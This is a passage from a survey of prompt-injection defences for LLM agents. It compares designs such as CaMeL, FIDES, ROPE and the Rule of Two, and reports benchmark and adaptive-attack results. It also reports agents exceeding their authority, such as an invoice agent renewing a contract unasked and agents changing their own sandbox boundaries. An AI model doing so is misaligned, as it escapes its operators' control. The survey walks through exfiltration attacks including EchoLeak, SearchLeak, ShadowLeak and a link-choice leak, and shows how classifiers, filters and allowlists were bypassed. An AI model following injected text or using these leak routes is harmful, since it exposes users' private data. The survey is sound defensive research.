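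$$W(z) = W(x) \cup W(y), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

Anyone who could have influenced either ingredient could have influenced the result, and only someone who may read both may read the result.

In the example, `address` comes from the notes and inherits their label, so its possible writers include everyone who can edit the notes. When the interpreter reaches the last line, it checks the policy. A rule that the recipient's address must come from a trusted source would stop the email. So would a rule that every recipient must be allowed to read the attachment, since the attacker is not allowed to read the attached budget.

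The rule about trusted sources would also stop the email if nobody had tampered with the notes, because Priya's real address and the attacker's have the same origin and therefore the same label. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such a call, which helps if the user knows Priya's address and checks the one in the request. Narisetty and colleagues point out that frequent approval requests tire people out, and that attackers can target the user's judgement as well. Where possible, it is better to get the address from somewhere an attacker can't write, such as the company directory.

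### FIDES, IsolateGPT and the cost of flexibility

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses labels but plans one step at a time instead of planning everything in advance. Its planner reads the results of earlier steps, except for data less trustworthy than what it has already read, which FIDES stores in named variables. In a list of emails, for instance, FIDES can hide the bodies and leave trusted fields visible. A policy can require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient both come from trusted data, while allowing untrusted text in the message itself.

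The planner can also send a quarantined model a question with a restricted set of answers. For the meeting task, the question is whether the emails contain a meeting request, and the only possible answers are yes and no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner reading it.

This gives up strict non-interference, because whoever wrote the email can now decide whether the agent creates an event. But an attacker who controls $k$ yes-or-no answers and nothing else that the planner reads can choose among at most $2^k$ sequences of actions, all of which the planner builds from its own request and tools. The attacker can still choose the details of the meeting. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their main tests because they found them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so those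 results don't show how well the feature works.

Secrecy raises a similar problem. To guarantee that outsiders learn nothing from an agent's behaviour, its designer would have to stop it from using any tool with visible effects once it had read anything secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive. FIDES stops an agent from directly copying secret data to people who aren't allowed to read it, but someone who can watch the agent's tool calls may still infer something about the data. For example, if an agent emails a supplier only when a secret bid is too high, sending the email reveals that the bid is too high, whatever the email says. CaMeL has the same weakness, and Narisetty and colleagues note that its own developers demonstrated two working leaks of this kind.

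*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) isolates the apps within an assistant that uses apps from many developers, such as an email app, a cloud drive and a travel service. Normally one language model handles them all, so an attacker can send an email that instructs it to fetch files from the drive. IsolateGPT gives each app its own language model and memory. The apps can communicate only through a central hub, in formats agreed beforehand, and ordinary software relays the messages.

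The hub makes its own plan from the user's request and notes which apps should be involved. If the email app unexpectedly requests a file from the drive, the user sees a warning and can refuse. Software can check simple messages, such as dates, but users have to screen free text unless they have already given permission. The design does not address attacks that stay inside one app, so a hostile email could take over the email app and misuse anything that app can do.

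Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a map-reduce pattern for handling many documents. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and another part of the agent gathers the matching files and sends them. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by writing a fake invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the same pattern for screening CVs, where a dishonest candidate might still raise their own score but couldn't lower anyone else's.

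| Design | What it keeps apart | What hostile text can still do | Tasks it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results and the choice of tools | Change what goes into the planned tool calls | Those whose next step depends on what the agent reads |
| Map-reduce | Each document and the others | Change the result for its own document | Those that require comparing documents |
| Dual LLM | Untrusted text and the model with tools | Supply false values | Those in which the planner has to see the text |
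| CaMeL | The same, plus untrusted values and sensitive tool inputs | Change values that the policy allows | Those whose steps or sensitive inputs come only from untrusted text, unless the user approves |
| FIDES | Untrusted data and the planner, according to labels | Choose among restricted answers, change permitted text | Those that require following instructions in untrusted files |
| IsolateGPT | Each app and the other apps | Take over the app that reads it | Few, but the user has to approve exchanges |

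Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer meaningful safety guarantees. They advise developers to decide what an agent is for and remove its other capabilities. This is reasonable advice for an invoice processor, but harder to follow for the makers of a general assistant, whose customers pay for it because it can do tasks that nobody listed in advance.

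### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A basic planner puts everything it reads into one prompt. A variable-passing planner hides every tool result and has no way to look inside. The task figures below come from runs without attacks, and the last column counts attacks that succeeded in separate runs:

| Planner | Policy check | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
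|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Basic | Yes | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| Variable-passing | No | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% | 46.5% | 0 |
| FIDES | No | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES | Yes | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

The policy check provides the security in FIDES. Without it, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open its variables and read the hostile text. The variables let the planner complete some tasks that the check would otherwise block.

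Costa and colleagues say that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both use policy checks. But replacing an unprotected agent with FIDES would lower average task completion from about 84% to 50%. Many of the banking tasks lost in the switch required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. In other cases GPT-4o mixed up the names of its variables or fetched untrusted data it didn't need.

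Better models should reduce the second kind of mistake. With o1, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Its average lead over the basic planner with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. But even a perfect model could not complete a task the policy forbids.

The zero in the last column excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successes against FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected these by hand and reclassified them because the policy had blocked or permitted the action, or because the attack had only changed some text. They also marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where hostile text appears in the benchmark. A real operator could not know these places in advance.

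CaMeL's reported results look better than those of FIDES. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. The difference may come largely from the models, since o3 is much more capable than GPT-4o.

CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Providers usually charge by the token, so it would cost nearly three times as much to run. Wang and colleagues similarly found that defences which control an agent's actions can cost up to three times as much as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT seems to add less overhead. In tests on a different set of tasks, it added less than 30% for about three-quarters of queries and did everything that a version without isolation could do.

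### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo makes these designs look more capable than they are, because most of its tasks have a fixed sequence of steps. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, has 60 tasks in software development, shopping and daily life that require the agent to revise its plan. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defences on AgentDyn with four models, and CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the models.

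CaMeL's score of zero is probably not due to its design alone. In 22 of the 60 tasks, the request names the action and every value the agent needs, so a program written from the request should complete at least some of them. CaMeL may have worked poorly with the benchmark's tools, or with models weaker than o3. Ma and colleagues also have a rival defence to promote. Even so, the drop from 77% on AgentDojo to zero on another benchmark is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on the AgentDojo figure.

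Hiding data from an agent's planner can cause mistakes even when no attacker is involved. In one example, a user asked an agent to send some SSH keys (used for logging in to other computers) to Alice Miller, whose address was in the inbox. A defence called PFI hid the addresses from the planner, much as the Dual LLM pattern would. Instead of using the hidden value, the planner made up an address for Alice and sent the keys there. It would not have made this mistake if it had been able to read the inbox.

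ROPE, a system by Ma and colleagues, lets the agent read everything and change its plan freely, but checks where sensitive values come from before any tool changes something or sends data out. A language model that reads only the user's request and other trusted information sets a rule for each sensitive value. For example, a rule might require a recipient's address to appear in the request or in a message from a sender the user named. Ordinary software then checks whether the value appears in an accepted source. The system relies on existing security measures, such as signed email, to establish who sent a message.

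With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ROPE completed 36.7% of AgentDyn tasks when there was no attack, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent and 15.0% for PFI. Standard attacks on ROPE succeeded 0.3% of the time. Rewording an attack can't change whether ROPE accepts a particular value, because the check ignores the surrounding text, but it can still change which actions the agent tries to take.

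ROPE also has the problem of Priya's address. One user asked an agent to pay an electricity bill by following the payment instructions in the bill. ROPE refused the payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill, which someone could have forged. For the payment to go through, the user would have to supply the account number or already have it on record. Of the 96 attack-free tasks that failed after a refusal, 83 failed for the same reason.

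### The OpenClaw experiment

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a simpler division on an email agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents. A reader agent sees the messages and can only store a summary, and an actor agent sees the summary and can send email. In the full design, the reader must write its summary in JSON, a standard data format, with named fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items.

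The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, an earlier Microsoft competition that attracted 461,640 submissions. Cheng and Tsao took the successful ones from its first phase and removed duplicates, which left 22,899. They ran these against a single undefended agent using GPT-5 Mini and kept the 649 that succeeded. They then tried those 649 against each part of the defence and against the whole:

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
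|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured summaries | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-text summaries | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured summaries | 0 | 0% |

Separating the agents mattered much more than the format. A single agent that writes structured summaries still reads the hostile email and can still send emails itself. It did worst against attacks meant to steal budget figures, 28.3% of which succeeded, compared with none when there were two agents.

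The way Cheng and Tsao chose the attacks makes the exact rates hard to interpret. The top row shows 100% because they kept only attacks that had succeeded against the undefended agent. Language models don't always respond in the same way, so some of the 649 attacks might have failed on a second run against that agent, and the comparison may therefore overstate how much the defences helped. They also convert the two successes into a rate of 0.009% of all 22,899 attacks. This assumes that none of the 22,250 attacks they left out would have succeeded against two agents, which is plausible but untested.

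The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that structured summaries help once the agents are separate. If attacks like these succeeded 0.46% of the time, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 649 attempts:

$$(1 - 0.0046)^{649} \approx 0.05$$

Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, call the defence structural because the agent that sends email (the actor) never sees the original message, only a summary written by another agent (the reader). The protection is only partly structural. The platform does stop the reader from sending email, whatever the reader has been told. But some of the injected content reached the summaries in 63.7% of cases, and although the actor did not act on it, the structure did not prevent it from doing so. The Dual LLM pattern would have kept the summaries away from the actor altogether. An attacker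 who knew about the arrangement could write an email designed to survive summarising, which Cheng and Tsao did not test.

### Adaptive attacks

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these defences mostly against fixed lists of attacks, as they once tested the filters that Nasr and colleagues later broke. To see whether these defences could be broken too, Narisetty's team attacked Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. A language model writes the list and can extend it as the agent works, so the team targeted that model by presenting the hostile action as a routine step that someone had already approved.

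The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time against an undefended agent and 4.2% against one protected by Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded less often against Progent, at 2.6%. Under the standard attack, Progent reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and increased the number of calls to a language model per task about 15-fold.

This is weak evidence that the defence is robust, because Narisetty and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a single adaptive attack that they wrote by hand. They suspect that disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. On the office tasks, even the undefended agent ignored every attack, so the result depends on the banking and Slack tasks. They did not attack CaMeL, FIDES or IsolateGPT. Their company, LaunchSafe, bases its security tools on this approach, though they openly acknowledge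 the test's limits.

Ma and colleagues ran a broader test on AgentDyn, using a program that rewrites each attack to suit the defence. Against DRIFT, which predicts the agent's actions from the request and lets a model approve changes, the attack success rate with one agent model rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. Attacks on Progent succeeded more than 12% of the time with two of the three models tested. PFI held up better, though attacks still succeeded more than 10% of the time with one model. ROPE was barely affected, but Ma and colleagues designed it themselves, and the program had only six rounds to improve each attack. They left out CaMeL because it completed no tasks even without an attack.

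As the designs would suggest, better wording helps an attacker wherever a language model that has read hostile text, directly or through a summary, can still influence what the agent may do, but not against software that compares a label with a rule. An attacker facing CaMeL or FIDES would do better to look for mislabeled data, a user who approves everything, or a harmful action that the policy allows.

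Some of ROPE's failures are of that last kind. In one, a user asked an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice, but a hostile instruction in the article led the agent to send her a phishing link. The recipient passed the check because the user had chosen Alice, and ROPE had no rule for the text of the message. CaMeL and FIDES could allow the same attack if their policies permitted untrusted text in messages to trusted people. Any policy that lets an agent forward such summaries must permit this.

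In another group of successful attacks, the agent took no harmful action but recommended the attacker's hotel to the user. CaMeL's stated goals exclude preventing attacks that only change what the agent tells people. Keeping untrusted text away from tool calls doesn't make a summary of that text accurate, and a user who believes a false summary may then take the action the attacker wanted.

### Use in products

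Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, see both companies and researchers moving towards the general idea of separating planning from action. Their examples include Anthropic's work on managed agents and designs like CaMeL. But a product can keep its planning model apart from the machine that runs its tools and still let that model read hostile text. Their survey does not measure how many products also label data and check the labels before each action.

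Some of these designs are available to developers. Wu and colleagues released IsolateGPT as a package for LlamaIndex, a widely used framework for building applications on language models. Anyone can give two OpenClaw agents different tools. Adding a policy check to an existing agent can be easier than rebuilding the agent around CaMeL. Progent can be placed between an agent and its tools without changing the agent, although it doesn't track where values come from.

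Products such as ChatGPT already ask users to confirm some irreversible actions. Confirmation is much easier to add than labels, and a user who read the address carefully would catch the email to the wrong Priya. It gives no guarantee, since the model that proposes the action may already have read the attacker's text.

Someone also has to decide which files, senders and database fields to label as trusted, and update those labels when the company connects a new source. Narisetty and colleagues write that every system they surveyed leaves this step under-specified. They mention a deployed form of FIDES that treats unlabeled data as trusted, so an operator who forgets to label a new source exposes the planner to whatever it contains.

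## Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

Hostile text will sometimes reach a model that can act on it, because someone has mislabelled a source or because the task requires the agent to read and act in the same session. Operators can prepare by assuming that an attacker already controls the model. David C advises designers to focus on safeguards that constrain the system's actions and contain no language model. CaMeL and related designs are elaborate examples, but most operators will start with more familiar measures, such as fewer permissions, a sandbox, blocked outbound connections and a person who approves the riskiest actions.

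### Privileges that depend on who wrote the content

David C repeats a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company can't open its files or send mail from an employee's account. An agent reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either, so that the stranger gains nothing by using the email to take over the agent.

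If the agent reads material from several people, a strict version of the rule leaves it only the privileges they all share. Let $P_0$ be the user's privileges and $P_1, \dots, P_n$ those of the people whose text is in the model's context, meaning the material it is currently working from. The agent may then have at most

$$P = P_0 \cap P_1 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

An agent can be limited to the privileges of the least trusted person whose text is in its context. After reading an email from a stranger, it can do almost nothing until it restarts with an empty context. Software outside the model has to enforce this rule, since a manipulated model would use whatever privileges it had. That software also has to know who wrote each piece of text.

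Under the strict rule, an assistant could summarise a stranger's email but couldn't check the user's calendar or send a reply. Many people want an assistant to do those things, so developers also use looser rules.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users never to give one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once. Together, these let an attacker put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. Even loading an image can send data out, because the image's web address can contain it. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

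Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state, for instance by deleting a file, or communicate externally.

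An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision from a person or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability because it includes damage as well as theft.

An assistant that reads mail, opens private files and sends messages has all three properties. A spam email could tell it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Meta works through a similar example and suggests a way to remove each property, but each has a cost and leaves some attacks possible:

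| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What the user would lose | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from new customers and other strangers | Writing from a trusted person's hijacked account |
| B | It runs in a test environment with no private mail or files | Most of the reason for having it | Making it send spam, if it can reach real addresses |
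| C | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft | Automatic replies to strangers | Distorting its summaries, or finding an outbound path that nobody blocked |

For most people, only the last arrangement is practical, because an inbox contains both private messages and messages from strangers. But "trusted recipients" is hard to define. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. Its messages could contain images from outside websites, so a manipulated agent could leak data when the user opened a message, even though the user seems like the safest possible recipient.

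Meta allows an agent to exchange one property for another during a session. For example, an agent could research a topic on the web without access to private data, then lose its outbound connection before opening internal systems. The connection has to stay off because hostile text from the web may still be in the agent's context. An agent that opened the private files first and then browsed the web would have all three properties at once.

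Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels any combination of two properties "Safe". That label overstates the rule's protection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel, the researcher who called prompt injection unsolved, said research had already shown attacks working when an agent has only two of the properties. He considers both rules helpful for limiting damage, but not complete defences.

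For example, an agent that reads public web pages and updates a public encyclopaedia has no private data, but a hostile page could make it delete articles. Meta could reply that the encyclopaedia is a sensitive system, so the agent has property B. The rule would then work, but only for a designer who has recognised in advance every system that an attacker might want to damage.

Meta describes the rule more carefully in its text than in the diagram, saying that the rule does not cover misinformation in the agent's answers, the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule works best as a quick test for the risk of data theft, and Meta calls it a supplement to least privilege.

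### What has to enforce each limit

A limit on a manipulated model is only useful if something other than the model enforces it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that "the model is never the control". A prompt telling an agent to keep records confidential does not provide a useful limit, because an attacker can manipulate the agent into ignoring it.

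The model also has to be unable to change the limit:

| Control | What enforces it | What the model must be unable to change |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The database or service that holds the data | The permissions of the account it uses |
| Refusal of tool calls by default | A program between the model and its tools | The list of permitted calls |
| Sandbox | The operating system or a virtual machine | The sandbox's settings |
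| Blocked outbound connections | A firewall or gateway outside the sandbox | The list of permitted destinations |
| Short-lived credentials | The service that issues them and the systems that check them | Their scope and expiry time |
| Reversible actions | Version control, or backups under a separate account | The saved copies |
| Human approval | Software that holds an action until a person decides | The decision, and the details the person sees |

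**Least privilege.** Rittenhouse and Johnson want the database to apply the user's own permissions to every search and filter the results before the model receives them. If a person can't open a record in the ordinary application, an agent working for that person shouldn't be able to open it either. The agent can still reach everything the user can see, which may be far more than the task needs.

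OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends setting an agent's permissions separately for each task. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. No attacker is involved. A permission that covered only approved invoices would have stopped the payment.

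A policy engine is an ordinary program that checks each tool call an agent proposes against a set of rules. It can refuse calls by default, allowing only those that a rule permits. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider this the most important measure for agents, and it keeps working when the model misbehaves. However, a list of permitted commands can help an attacker if it is too broad. Fogel said that in some attacks the list had already approved the commands the attacker needed.

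Broad lists of allowed commands are common among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. It puts rules that allow any command at 5% and rules that allow a whole programming language, such as Python, at 43%. The second kind is hardly safer, because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything.

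A safe list of tools can also become unsafe when the tools change. OpenAI points out that a connection that only reads data today may gain the ability to write after an update, so operators should block new functions until someone has reviewed them. They should also review functions in combination, because access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages may each be acceptable alone but together could allow an attacker to steal the data.

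**Sandboxes.** A sandbox restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The restriction has to apply to all of the agent's tools. Developers often keep passwords in files that they exclude from version control, and Google's coding tool Antigravity didn't let its agent open these files with the file-reading tool. Willison describes an attack, demonstrated by the security company PromptArmor, in which the agent read such a file with a shell command instead.

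Fogel also described cases where an agent's output changed the boundaries of its own sandbox. An operator can prevent this by keeping the sandbox's settings outside it, in files that the agent's account can't write to. In 2026, misconfigured test networks let agents reach real outside systems, so operators should check from inside a sandbox that forbidden connections fail.

**Credentials.** OpenAI advises companies not to give agents passwords or long-lived keys. A separate service should issue a credential that works for one task and one resource, expires soon, and stays out of the model's context. A manipulated model can't reveal a key it never received, but it can still misuse the access while the task lasts, so the credential's scope matters as much as its lifetime. When a coding agent has to see a key, Willison recommends using an account with a strict spending limit and no connection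 to live systems.

**Reversible actions.** An operator can let an agent propose changes but not make them. In another of OpenAI's examples, a coding agent may fix a bug and submit a draft, but only someone else can add it to the product. If the project's files contain an instruction to switch off a security test, the agent may waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage is limited to the draft. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, because an agent that can delete both the data and the backups can make any damage permanent.

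Backups can't undo data theft, because the attacker still has a copy. OpenAI warns that even a harmless-looking task, such as reading customer records to draft a reply, may expose data through another permitted path before anyone reviews the draft.

### Outbound limits and how they failed

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated data theft between 2023 and 2025, and says the vendors usually responded by blocking the route the data had taken. A vendor can do this without knowing how to stop prompt injection, but has to find every route the data could take.

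In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security privately reported a flaw, later designated CVE-2025-32711, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could exploit it with a single email. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow instructions hidden in the email, and put confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software would then request the image automatically, which would send the information to the attacker.

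The attack passed three of Microsoft's protections:

| Boundary | How it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The email read like an ordinary business request to a person |
| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | It recognised one way of writing a link but missed another |
| A browser rule that limited where images could come from | It allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request |

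Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Customers did not have to act, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing embedded images and that style of link from incoming outside mail. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. In CERT/CC's terms, the new link filtering fixed the faulty filter but only mitigated prompt injection. The customer options go further because they can remove the untrusted input.

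*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

**SearchLeak.** A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to get data out of Copilot (Taler, *SearchLeak*, 2026). The attacker sent the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft website. The link contained instructions, and clicking it made Copilot follow them as though the victim had typed them. Copilot could then search the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image.

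Microsoft made such images harmless only after Copilot had finished writing its answer, but the victim's browser loaded them while the answer was still arriving. The rule on image sources failed in much the same way as before, this time because it allowed Microsoft's Bing search engine, which would fetch an outside address to analyse the picture there. Microsoft has since patched the flaw (CVE-2026-42824). Taler recommends checking answers as they are displayed, and treating any permitted site that fetches addresses for its users as a possible way for data to leak.

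The Rule of Two also handles SearchLeak poorly. An assistant that read mail only from trusted senders would seem to lack property A, but it would still have been vulnerable because the hostile text arrived as the user's own request.

**Permitted sites.** The list of permitted sites included Teams and Bing because Microsoft runs them, but they would forward a request to anyone. Other lists have failed because a site's name doesn't show who receives the data. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could by default contact only certain sites, including Anthropic's service for developers. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that a manipulated agent could upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. Salesforce's list for its Agentforce product included a domain that the company had let expire. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data. Salesforce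 corrected the list and added a check that stops its agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

A company's own firewall can't enforce these limits if the agent runs elsewhere. In 2025, researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its network. OpenAI received the report in June and fixed the flaw in early August.

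Anthropic tried a stricter rule for Claude's web tool in ordinary chats, which can contain private details from earlier conversations. Claude could open a web address only if the user had typed that exact address or Anthropic's search tool had returned it, so a manipulated model couldn't add stolen data to an address and visit it. Willison admired this design because software could apply the rule without judging anyone's intentions.

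Claude could also open links on pages it had already visited, however. Ayush Paul, a researcher, built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out information by choosing links. If a page offers $m$ links, a sequence of $k$ choices can convey any of

$$m^k$$

messages. With 26 links, ten page visits are enough for any ten-letter name. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, although every address that Claude visited was one the attacker had written in advance. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and by July 2026 it had stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched. That removes the loophole, but Claude can no longer follow a trail of links by itself.

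### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI combines several of these restrictions in one optional ChatGPT setting, Lockdown Mode. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing in this mode uses stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. By June 2026 the company was offering the mode to personal accounts, including free ones.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what users give up when they turn the setting on. ChatGPT can't carry out deep research, act as an agent or download files for analysis, and it may not display images from the web. The attacks above used features of this kind, and blocking them doesn't depend on a language model recognising an attack. Users can switch the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient, but someone in a hurry may remove the protection just when they need it.

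The mode does not stop a hostile instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file from distorting an answer, and it does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to permit actions that change something in an app unless they are confident that no attacker could see the result. OpenAI does not guarantee that data can't escape.

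OpenAI says most people don't need the mode. Willison thinks it looks very good, but he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief. That seems right, because the ordinary settings leave all these features available and rely on other defences to prevent their misuse.

### Human approval and fatigue

Asking a person to approve each risky action works only if the person reads the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests. Most of those requests were probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped paying attention.

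Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% refused when they had already answered 50 or more requests. Developers at work may be more careful, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. But that difference doesn't as easily explain why testers refused less often later in a session.

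Anthropic also ran the same commands through a classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%, and 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through.

People may review an agent's requests better when they get fewer of them, about larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. The gap suggests that users read the plans, but not necessarily that they notice danger more often, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

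Since 14 August 2026, the classifier has replaced most approval requests by default in new Claude Code sessions on several plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. Hostile text on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't argue for a bad action.

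An early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not want it to delete the history.

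Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because even without it only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. Nasr and colleagues found with other defences that testing a system with attacks prepared for something else can make it look much safer than it is.

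Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but wants more independent evidence. He gives the example of a malicious software package that instructs the agent to install a second package, which steals data, before running some tests. Installing something before a test is routine, so he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it. A firewall that blocked unknown destinations could stop the stolen data from leaving even if the package went undetected.

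Anthropic has also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks. But the classifier is a model, and it still has to recognise that an action falls under this rule. OpenAI advises that such a model should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

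### Asking once for each recipient

Another way to reduce fatigue is to save users' answers. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built a system called GAAP that asks users which information may go to whom. Suppose an agent is checking a user in for a flight. When it first tries to send the user's passport number to the airline, GAAP pauses it and asks the user for permission. If the user agrees, GAAP saves the answer and lets the agent send that number to that airline again without asking.

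Like CaMeL, GAAP uses ordinary software to track data as the agent works, but it also keeps a log of what the user has disclosed in earlier tasks. If the user later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as if it might contain the passport number and checks whether the friend is allowed to receive that number.

In tests by Stanley and colleagues, GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose data without permission and lowered the agent's success rate on tasks by at most 10%. GAAP's questions to users are easier to answer than requests to approve a computer command, because they name the information and the recipient. But if a user approves the wrong recipient, GAAP saves the mistaken permission.

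GAAP needs someone to describe what each tool reveals and to whom, and users have to keep private data out of their instructions to the agent. It protects only confidentiality, so a manipulated agent couldn't send a user's passport number to a stranger but could still cancel the user's flight.

### Stopping an agent that has gone wrong

An attacker usually needs several attempts to get past these limits, which gives the operator a chance to notice the attack. David C recommends recording failed tool calls, because they may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. Claude Code hands decisions back to the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process.

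Rittenhouse and Johnson want software to suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person. They suggest collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning these rules, and starting with the riskiest agents. Those agents have to run without tuned rules in the meantime. A policy engine that refuses calls by default protects the operator from the first day.

OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and withdrawing its access are separate steps. A credential the agent has already passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops, and cancelling the credential doesn't halt work already under way. Operators need to be able to do both, and to check afterwards that the work has stopped.

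## Protecting systems that sense the physical world

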